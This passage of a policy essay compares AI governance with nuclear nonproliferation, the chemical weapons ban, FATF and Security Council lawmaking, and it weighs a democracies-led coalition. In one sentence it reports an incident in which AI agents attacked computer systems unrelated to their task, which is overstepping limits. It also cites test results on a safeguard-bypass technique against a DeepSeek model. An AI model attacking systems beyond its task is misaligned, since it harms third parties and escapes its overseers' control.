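All three customers were NPT parties when they first bought from him, and most of the workshops were in states that were also parties. Pakistan was not a party, so the NPT did not forbid its exports. A non-party can therefore do harm well beyond its own programme by supplying parties that want to cheat. A ban on trade between parties and non-parties doesn't stop this if the parties' customs officers miss the shipments. The Security Council responded in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports.

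North Korea learned a good deal about making nuclear weapons while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had a reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium and a uranium programme that Khan had helped. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Nobody punished the withdrawal itself in any way that made North Korea reverse it.

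### What members did in secret

Iraq had been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for over twenty years when the Gulf War of 1991 exposed its nuclear weapons programme. IAEA inspectors had routinely visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, but their job was to check the material Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work went on in buildings there that they did not enter. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers found equipment for enriching uranium by a method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned.

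In response, the agency adopted an Additional Protocol in 1997, which requires states to give more information and lets inspectors visit undeclared sites. But accepting it is voluntary. Libya, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975, kept buying from Khan until December 2003, when it gave up its programme after secret talks with Britain and the United States.

Belonging to the treaty probably made it slightly easier for Iraq to cheat. As a member in good standing, it could buy a reactor from France and laboratories from Italy, and send its scientists abroad to train. An AI agreement that rewarded members with chips would carry a more acute version of this risk. But the inspectors in Iraq failed because their powers were too narrow, and the remedy was to widen those powers. Expelling Iraq would have removed the inspectors altogether.

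Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, and the United States bombed Iranian facilities that were under international inspection, while North Korea has built up a nuclear arsenal outside the treaty and has not been bombed. Governments deciding whether to join or leave an AI regime may notice this difference.

### The suppliers' club and its exception for India

In response to India's 1974 nuclear test, nuclear exporters formed a second, smaller body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It first met in London in 1975 with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had not joined the NPT and the Soviet Union was not a democracy, but both were included because they could sell what a country needed to build a bomb.

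The group has since grown to 48 governments, including China, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Its members agree to export listed goods only under certain conditions, though the guidelines are not legally binding. When a party to the NPT supplies a state outside the treaty, the NPT requires inspection only of the material and equipment supplied. In 1992 the group closed this gap by adopting a guideline that members should not supply a state without recognised nuclear status unless *all* its nuclear material was under inspection. This excluded India, Pakistan and Israel from most of the trade.

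In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India at Washington's request. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to drop their objections. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and kept the other eight and its weapons plants off limits.

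Supporters pointed out that India, unlike Pakistan, had not sold bomb technology, and that inspecting some reactors was better than inspecting none. Some also said India's democracy was a reason to trust it. Critics replied that the group was rewarding a state for staying out. India could fuel its power stations with imported uranium and keep more of its own for bombs.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its trade rules without requiring it to stop making weapons material. The Montreal Protocol also let parties trade with an outsider, but the outsider first had to show that it was keeping to the protocol's limits. The exemption applied only to India and set no standard that other states could try to meet, so Pakistan could reasonably conclude that the criterion was friendship with Washington. China went on to sell Pakistan more reactors, saying that earlier contracts covered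 them. In 2016 Rafael Grossi, who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, drafted nine general commitments for applicants outside the NPT, but the members did not agree on them. India still cannot join because the group works by consensus and China objects.

The suppliers' club is a better precedent than the NPT for denying states AI chips, because a few exporters can set one up quickly, without waiting for everyone else. Its weakness is that those exporters can also waive the rules for a customer they like.

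### The chemical weapons ban and its trade rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, applies the same rules to every party. Each must destroy its chemical weapons and let inspectors in. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023.

Ordinary industry uses many of the same chemicals as weapon-makers do, so the convention divides them into three lists, called schedules, and treats trade with non-parties differently for each:

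| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX | Banned from the start |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | Banned in both directions since April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use |

The parties also considered a ban for the third list but never adopted one, probably because trade volumes are so large. AI regulators would face the same choice over ordinary computer chips.

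The convention began with 87 parties and had 193 by 2025, which left only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan outside. The trade rules had some influence on ratification. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify in 1997 partly because they feared losing exports worth up to $600 million a year, by their trade association's estimate. The rules have not brought in the last few states, which stay out for military reasons. Egypt has long said that it will not join until Israel joins the NPT.

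Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. International inspectors removed and destroyed the stockpile it declared, about 1,300 tonnes. But Syria had not declared everything, and investigators found that its air force used sarin in 2017. In 2021 the other parties suspended its rights to vote and to hold office but left all its duties in place. Parties to a treaty can therefore suspend a member's vote for breaking the rules while still holding it to them, and they can base that decision on the member's conduct rather than on whether it is a democracy.

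### Why nonproliferation may be the foundation for AI

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare ways states might govern AI with military uses. They think an approach they call NPT+ is the most feasible. It would keep the most dangerous technology within a small club of major powers, develop norms for how the club uses it, and compensate other countries with access to the benefits. Those countries might, for instance, use advanced models over the internet without holding the models or the chips.

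Their first reason is precedent. They reviewed arms control treaties back to 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful weapon that had no substitute. They argue that the great powers gave up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones, and even then the treaty had no inspections and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

A nonproliferation regime is also easier to start because it preserves the lead of the states that have to enforce it and can begin without the consent of the states it restricts, as American export controls on chips did. Monitoring goods that cross a border is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country. Some argue that states also gain less from cheating, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

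The nuclear record gives this some support. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. Nine have them today. The treaty doesn't fully explain the low number, since many of its members never wanted nuclear weapons and others relied on American or Soviet protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say the regime worked because the major powers made it central to their foreign policy.

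### Why it may work less well

They warn that all such regimes tend to erode. Excluded countries resent being put at a disadvantage, and exporters want to sell. Powerful states ignore violations by friendly countries, as critics would say of the exemption for India. Monitoring is difficult even for nuclear technology, and is likely to be harder for most of AI.

Their main doubt is whether the club's own members would stop racing. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a first strike and hit back, an extra warhead added little, and the two could agree to cut their numbers. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar plateau. If a better model always brings a further advantage, members will keep racing and taking risks, and NPT+ will not be enough to prevent a catastrophe even if it keeps others out. Retaliation may also fail to deter cheating if one successful breach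 makes the cheat too powerful to punish.

An agreement to limit frontier training most needs to restrain the United States and China, which lead in AI. The NPT restrains everyone except the states in the equivalent position, the nuclear powers. It therefore offers a tested way to deal with the other 190 or so countries, but almost no guidance on how to restrain the two leaders. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, which goes far beyond what the NPT requires of nuclear powers.

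The point about the tenth country holds for military balance, but a tenth laboratory that trains a model it cannot control adds about as much risk of an accident as the first did. Deterrence has kept the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty from using their bombs, but it would not prevent an accident.

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, argues that the comparison does more harm than good by distracting from practical rules for particular sectors. This is a fair objection to treating all AI like plutonium, but it has less force against a limit on a few enormous training runs, which do depend on a scarce physical input.

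### Plutonium, chips and copied files

Nuclear inspectors work rather like auditors. At each site they compare what the books say should be there with what they can measure:

missing material = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30 should have 90. If inspectors measure 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

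| | Plutonium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg | Thousands of chips | A single copy |
| Who can make it | States with reactors and reprocessing plants | A handful of companies | Anyone with a copy can make another |
| Does theft leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does misuse require moving it? | Usually | No | No |

Chips are easier to audit than plutonium in one way, because inspectors can count them exactly. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error would hide enough for ten bombs. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a running ledger of all advanced chips, which the narrow supply chain makes plausible.

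But inspectors could account for every chip and still miss an illegal training run, because chips can carry one out without being moved. Plutonium normally has to leave its declared location to become a bomb. Inspectors would also have less time. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state would need weeks to turn it into a weapon. A large cluster could finish a run banned by the draft AI treaty within two days, so inspectors would have to monitor such clusters continuously. Chips also have many more uses than plutonium, so a country loses more by giving them up than by doing without a reprocessing plant.

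The audit cannot detect the theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Khan needed factories and middlemen in several countries to supply Libya, and after about six years of purchases Libya still had no working enrichment plant. Someone who obtained the weights of a dangerous model would need only enough chips to run it, far fewer than it took to train.

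## What is the case for admitting only democracies?

The record of secret nuclear programmes is one reason to distrust autocracies as treaty partners. Supporters of democracies-only membership add that autocracies would misuse shared technology, that democracies would agree sooner and on stricter rules, and that governments that do not answer to voters should not write rules for everyone else. These arguments are independent of one another, and they do not all support the same kind of exclusion.

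### Do democracies keep their promises better?

Democratic leaders can lose the next election if the courts or the press catch them breaking a treaty, while autocrats who control the courts, the press and elections have less to fear.

Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff applied this idea to trade in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002). When prices rise, voters can't easily tell whether to blame bad luck or their government's favours to protected industries. A trade agreement helps them tell, because a foreign partner will complain if the government breaks it. This gives leaders an electoral reason to sign one. In data from after the Second World War, pairs of democracies were about four times as likely to form a trade agreement as pairs of autocracies.

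That finding is about signing agreements, and studies disagree about whether democracies are more likely to keep them. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that democracies were less likely to abandon an ally in alliances between 1816 and 1944. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch's *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) concluded the opposite, partly because changing majorities can undo a previous government's promises. Beth Simmons's *International Law and State Behavior* (2000) found that states with a strong rule of law more often kept promises to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments, but that democracy in itself did not help.

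Autocracies also differ from one another. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that senior officials in many one-party states can punish a leader who backs down from a public commitment, whereas a dictator with purely personal power has little to fear from colleagues. China once fitted the first description well, but has fitted it less clearly since Xi Jinping abolished the presidential term limit in 2018.

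The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, suffered from both kinds of unreliability. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The United States later gave the required six months' notice and left the treaty in June 2002. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued President George W. Bush for leaving without the consent of Congress, but a federal court dismissed the case, and voters re-elected him in 2004.

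President Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. China and Russia, the two autocracies that had negotiated the deal alongside the Western powers, stayed in. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

Leaving openly is better than cheating, because the other parties at least know they need to respond. But an AI agreement might have to last through several American elections, and the United States could end it by leaving.

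Democracies seem to find it harder to keep a breach secret. The Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme for well over a decade after promising to give up such weapons. The United States had ratified the UN Convention against Torture, but in 2002 the CIA began to torture prisoners at secret sites, which the Washington Post revealed in 2005. Even a three-year delay in discovering a breach would be much too long for AI, since a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in days.

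Inspectors would therefore have to watch democracies too. Distrust of autocracies justifies withholding chips from them until inspectors are satisfied and denying a suspected state a vote on its own inspection, but not releasing autocracies from their duties.

### What could an autocracy do with shared technology?

Autocrats have always needed large numbers of people to watch, censor and arrest their opponents. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI could remove this limit on repression. It cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition with other biometric data and monitoring of communications, and China's sales of surveillance technology to other autocracies.

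The paper's military argument is that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The paper also describes a hypothetical in which a Chinese laboratory was the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Beijing could then have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable system.

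The essay *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* replies that a country's authoritarianism is an internal characteristic and does not make it a threat to others. This is a fair objection to treating every autocracy as a military danger, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about repression, because the people under surveillance matter whichever country they live in. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, adds that the United States is the country currently relying on AI for military dominance. Military rivalry gives a government a reason to withhold technology from its rivals, whatever their form of government.

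The risk also depends on what members share:

| What members might share | How it could reduce catastrophic risk | How an autocracy could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | As a reward for accepting inspections | To train or run models for surveillance and war |
| Model weights | Other governments could test the model | For hacking or surveillance, with no way to take the model back |
| Use of a model over the internet | As a reward that the provider can withdraw | For smaller-scale misuse that the provider may detect |
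| Methods for making models follow instructions | Fewer accidents | To make AI censors and weapons more dependable |
| Reports of dangerous incidents | Other developers could look for the same flaw | To learn about a rival's abilities |

Incident reports are probably the safest of these to share, and chips and weights the most dangerous. Helping a rival avoid accidents has a precedent. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) describes how American officials told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

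The fear of misuse therefore supports excluding autocracies from some benefits, but it hardly justifies leaving them free of duties. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. In American government tests using a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If Chinese developers are less careful, it is more important to bind them to common rules.

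### Would a club of democracies agree faster?

Suppose a group decides by consensus and each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. A group of seven will reach consensus 70 per cent of the time. A group of 88, the number of democracies the V-Dem Institute counted at the end of 2024, will reach it only 1 per cent of the time. If shared values reduce each member's chance of objecting to 1 per cent, the group of 88 will reach consensus 41 per cent of the time.

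Democracies gain from excluding other states only if they want similar AI rules, and at present they do not. Even the EU, a group of 27 neighbouring democracies, needed more than three years to get its AI Act from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to taking effect in August 2024. In 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed. In September 2026, Leicht and Singer reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Trump had shown no interest in a coordinated slowdown and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Other democracies might agree quickly without the United States, but their agreement would not cover most training of frontier AI models.

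An even smaller group might be enough to begin with. *America First* speculates that coordination among American laboratories alone could slow frontier AI development while preserving their lead. Those laboratories might need protection from antitrust law, but not a treaty.

The argument from speed supports letting a few willing states write the first rules, but those states need not be democracies. It also supports denying other states a vote only while the group is drafting, or for as long as it decides by consensus. Majority voting would remove much of the delay.

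### Whose consent makes the rules legitimate?

One argument for letting only democracies make international rules is that their governments answer to their citizens and so can claim to speak for them, while an autocrat may speak only for a ruling party. The best-known account of legitimacy in this field gives democracies a special role but does not limit rule-making to them.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane define a legitimate institution as one with the right to rule. It must be justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and others must have reason to comply even with rules they would not have chosen. They propose three kinds of test:

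- **Consent.** Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution.
- **Conduct.** The institution must not persist in violating basic human rights, must not be clearly worse than a feasible alternative, and must broadly live up to its own aims and procedures.
- **Openness.** Outsiders must have enough reliable information to judge its conduct, and people must be able to challenge its goals and the way it answers for its decisions.

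Buchanan and Keohane do not require every member state to be a democracy. They give little moral weight to the consent of governments that do not represent their people, so China's signature would add little legitimacy. But China's membership would not make the institution illegitimate if the democracies still consented and the institution passed the other tests for legitimacy. A club of democracies that operated in secret could fail those tests.

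Their earlier article, *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), offers more support for admitting only democracies. It suggests that if the UN Security Council cannot agree on preventive military action, a coalition of democracies might authorise it, provided that the coalition answers for its decisions afterwards. Even then, the coalition would act only after a body that includes autocracies had failed to agree.

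Exclusion also leaves many people without any representation. V-Dem estimated that 72 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024. Even if one counts India as a democracy, which V-Dem does not, the share is more than half. The governments of these people may represent them badly, but a committee of foreign democracies does not represent them at all. The argument from legitimacy thus supports letting democracies, as a group, reject a rule, as the Montreal Protocol's double majority lets developed countries do.

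### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei has made the fullest current case for a coalition led by democracies. His argument is mainly about military power and repression. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he predicts that AI will soon be the main source of any nation's military and economic strength. He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, ten million of whom could work on military strategy and another ten million on weapons research. He suggests that a nation three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

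He proposes that democracies share AI chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, and spread the economic benefits, including to developing countries. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and protect their citizens from AI surveillance by their own governments. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

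Amodei's proposed coalition would start with democracies but later admit less naturally aligned countries that were willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. The proposal is therefore looser than a democracies-only rule, and could leave room for a partner such as Singapore.

#### Two versions of 2028

In a May paper, Anthropic had already described what it thought would happen with and without such a policy. In the first scenario, the United States has tightened its chip controls, disrupted distillation and encouraged democracies to adopt AI faster. Democracies set the rules and hold a lead that Anthropic thinks could reach 12 to 24 months. In the second scenario, the United States has done none of this, and Chinese companies have used American computing power to catch up or move ahead.

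The paper supports the first partly on safety grounds. It argues that if the two countries are level, companies will feel more pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments will be reluctant to regulate them. But a lead over China does not stop American companies from competing with each other.

#### Slowing down in three steps

In September Amodei called for a slower pace of development. He had concluded that AI systems were speeding up the creation of their successors, and was alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

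1. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's. They check its safety practices and report incidents, rather as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
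3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step excludes autocracies, and the third tries to bring them in. Verification is therefore the main obstacle to Amodei's version of universal membership. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verifying AI agreements as in its early stages.

Amodei's follow-up essay in November dealt with China briefly. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also backed three bills to tighten chip controls.

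#### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would benefit from much of this. Chip controls and action against distillation would hold back Chinese companies that sell competing models more cheaply, and an industry-wide limit on progress could help the leading company stay ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was promoting a $30 trillion market while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company went public in November.

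Other parts of the programme could cost Anthropic money. Amodei wants compulsory outside testing and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including Anthropic's. His financial interest doesn't make his claims about China false, but it is a good reason to check them against other evidence.

### How much delay can a lead buy?

Amodei thinks any slowdown among democracies should be no longer than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. A longer one, he argues, would let Chinese projects pull ahead and gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

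Suppose that both sides normally improve at the same speed and the democracies lead by *L* months. They slow to a fraction *r* of normal speed while the outsider continues at a fraction *q*. As long as *q* is greater than *r*, the lead disappears after

t = L / (q − r)

months. By then the democracies have delayed their own progress by (1 − *r*) × *t* months.

| Lead (months) | Democracies' speed | Outsider's speed | Lead disappears after | Democracies' progress delayed by |
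|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half | Full | 16 months | 8 months |
| 8 | Half | Three-quarters | 32 months | 16 months |
| 8 | Half | Half | Never | No limit |
| 24 | Half | Full | 48 months | 24 months |

If a country outside the agreement continues at full speed, the democracies can delay their own progress only by the length of their lead before they fall behind, however they spread the slowdown. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The democracies' current lead is roughly eight months, so they could not gain that much time alone, even if they gave up all of it.

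He would probably not want them to. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he suggested that a two-year lead might let the United States spend six months on safety. At the same ratio, an eight-month lead would allow only two months.

Democracies can gain time by extending their lead or by slowing the outsider, and chip controls may do some of each. But two analyses give reasons to doubt that a large lead would last. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls China an "aggressive fast follower" whose laboratories tend to trail by months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable commodities, citing the coding tool Cursor, where the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025.

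An agreement that also slowed China would gain time without using up the lead, so Amodei's own target of a year or two is a strong reason to pursue his third step early.

### Accidents that cross the coalition's border

The most direct criticism of the June essay came from Jordan Ryan at the Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) agrees with Amodei about the danger and the need for governments to be able to block unsafe models. But Ryan argues that a catastrophic loss of control "would not distinguish between members and non-members", and neither would a biological weapon designed with AI.

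Ryan argues that governance needs verification and legitimacy, and that a closed coalition would struggle to provide either. Inspectors have to see the places where the danger arises, including in countries the coalition distrusts. States are also more likely to comply with rules they helped write. Ryan adds that developing countries, many of which have weak health systems and poor cyber defences, appear in the essay only as recipients of benefits.

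Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly start a process on verifying frontier AI, and that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks have a central role in setting standards. Arms control specialists would help design inspections for rivals that do not trust each other. A body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

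The criticism is a strong argument against exempting autocracies from duties, but a weaker one against starting with a coalition, because a General Assembly process cannot force China to admit inspectors to its data centres. Ryan acknowledges that verification is hard, noting that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after years of negotiation, but sees this as a reason to begin early.

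#### Does a lead bring bargaining power?

Supporters of a coalition reply that a lead gives democracies bargaining power and time to make their own systems safe. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. It also recommends developing verification technology so that governments that distrust each other can make agreements.

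Nuclear history only partly supports this reply. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. But the United States had already begun to build missile defences, and its willingness to limit them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably helped to win Soviet agreement.

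In that case, the United States had something valuable that it was willing to give up. A lead in AI would give democracies similar leverage only if they offered to limit how they used it or to share some of its benefits. China would have little reason to sign a treaty that made its inferior position permanent.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that a large American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites an earlier report that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI if they thought a decisive breakthrough was near. He also objects that Amodei fears losing control of advanced AI yet expects it to obey whichever state builds it. A lead helps protect a country from losing control of its own systems only if developers use the extra time to reduce that risk.

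### What would exclusion do to China?

A rule that kept China out of an agreement's duties would leave the second-largest AI power free to train without limits. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic said in a recent report that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The analysis infers that both the United States and China would have to take part.

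Exclusion would also remove one of China's incentives to behave well. If only democracies could join, China could stop every dangerous training run and open its data centres to inspectors, but it still wouldn't qualify until it gave up one-party rule. Amodei's test is more flexible because it depends on conduct, but China would still have to abandon AI-powered repression. There are good moral reasons to demand that, but requiring it for entry would tie an agreement on AI accidents to a dispute about how the Communist Party governs. A narrower test, covering training limits and inspections, would reward the conduct that matters most for catastrophic risk.

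Excluding China only from an agreement's benefits would change less, since it already faces American chip controls. Democracies could keep withholding chips and model weights from China while exchanging warnings with it about dangerous incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that Washington will propose an incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Amodei told CBS News in September that the two countries could probably also agree to ban the use of AI for biological weapons.

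Denying China a vote would keep it from blocking the rules, but it might make Chinese developers more suspicious of them. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in September that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He was objecting to control by a few American companies, but a coalition that reserved frontier AI for its members could prompt similar objections.

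China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. If it did, China could not sign a treaty open only to democracies.

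## Could a democratic core set minimum obligations for every state?

One proposed compromise would divide an AI agreement into two tiers. A democratic core of states would make the rules and take on the deepest commitments, while all other states would accept only a short list of minimum obligations meant to bind everyone. The democracies could keep sole voting power without leaving other states free to train dangerous models. But they would have to persuade other governments to accept duties from a body in which those governments have no say.

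### What a treaty can ask of non-parties

Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which keeps a treaty from imposing duties on a state without its consent, applies to rights too. The next four articles explain what counts as consent from a third state, meaning one that is not a party, and what follows from it:

- **Duties (Article 35).** The parties must intend to create the duty, and the third state must expressly accept it in writing.
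- **Rights (Article 36).** The parties can offer outsiders a right, and the law normally presumes that they agree unless they indicate otherwise. A state that uses the right must meet the conditions attached to it.
- **Changes (Article 37).** The parties cannot alter a duty that a third state has accepted without its consent, unless they agreed otherwise. They can withdraw a right unless they meant it to be permanent.
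- **Custom (Article 38).** A treaty rule can bind outsiders once it has become customary international law, which happens when states generally follow it and regard it as legally required.

A state can accept a right by staying silent, but it must accept a duty expressly, so a democratic core could not impose a training limit on China without its consent. The core could offer every state the right to buy advanced chips on condition that the buyer kept to the limit, but this would only influence states that wanted the chips and couldn't get them elsewhere.

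Customary law is less promising because it usually grows out of years of widespread practice. A state that objects persistently while a rule is forming is also generally not bound by that rule.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained through an unlawful threat of force. When governments negotiated the convention in the late 1960s, many developing countries tried to extend the article to economic pressure, but they failed. A democratic core is therefore fairly free to use trade to get other states to sign, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did.

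### How the Financial Action Task Force reaches 200 jurisdictions

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has spread its standards against money laundering and terrorist financing to most of the world without a treaty. Its roughly 40 members write the standards. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, notes that each member has a de facto veto and that most are high-income countries. Other states take part through nine regional bodies. According to FATF's *Supporting the Global Network to strengthen the fight against illicit finance* (2025), the whole network has more than 200 jurisdictions, all committed to the same standards and evaluation system.

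FATF's standards are only recommendations, and its main sanction is publicity. A team of experts reviews a country's laws, visits to see how well the authorities apply them, and writes a report. FATF's members then decide whether to put the country on a public list. The "grey list" is for countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and the "black list" is for those that FATF considers high-risk. Members tell their banks to take extra care with black-listed countries or, in the worst cases, to restrict business with them.

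Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that on 30 October FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but asks only for extra checks on Myanmar.

Researchers disagree about why the lists work. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved money away from listed countries, which made ignoring the standards more expensive. Listing also significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. But Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reran such models with more complete data, and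 the effect on banks' cross-border liabilities disappeared. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment.

Both studies could be partly right if governments passed the laws because they expected investors to leave, whether or not investors did. Banks may have less reason to react to a list of countries than governments assume, because they can buy detailed information about individual clients. Denying chips would be a more definite penalty, since a buyer either receives them or does not.

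FATF's influence also has limits that matter for AI. Many governments adopted its standards without applying them well, and a training limit that governments adopted but didn't enforce would prevent nothing. The black list has not made Iran or North Korea comply. FATF was also slow to use this kind of pressure, publishing its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, eleven years after it began.

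FATF is also not a democratic core, since China and Saudi Arabia are members. It judges countries by their financial controls, and at least eighteen official American allies have been on its grey list of countries with weak controls (Zerden 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*).

### Laws from the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on states without their individual consent, because every state that joins the UN promises to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council used this power in April 2004, after the exposure of Khan's nuclear smuggling network, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution forbids states to help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass laws against such activity and to control the materials needed for these weapons.

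The Council asked each state for a first report on implementation within six months, but two years later 62 states had not sent one. By 2022 all but a handful had done so. The reports are governments' own accounts, and the committee that collects them has no power to inspect or punish states. Its reviews have found larger gaps in controls on biological materials than in controls on nuclear or chemical ones.

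Several governments objected to the Council acting as a legislature. Pakistan, then an elected member, argued that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was poorly suited to overseeing nonproliferation. India warned that the Council was taking over a function that belonged to states negotiating as equals. Pakistan voted for the resolution anyway. China, which could have vetoed it, had a reference to intercepting shipments removed before the vote.

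The vetoes make this route almost useless to a democratic core, because China or Russia could block any AI resolution aimed at them. It would be more useful to a coalition led by the United States and China. If those two agreed on training limits and no other permanent member vetoed them, the Council could extend the limits to every other state in one vote. Pakistan's complaint would then apply to AI too, since the states writing the rules would be the ones that already had the technology.

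### The Council of Europe's invitation

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, follows the usual practice of inviting outsiders to join. Once it is in force, the organisation can invite a country from any continent to accede if all the existing parties agree. A single party could therefore keep China out. China might not want to join anyway, because the convention requires parties to protect democratic institutions and human rights from harmful uses of AI.

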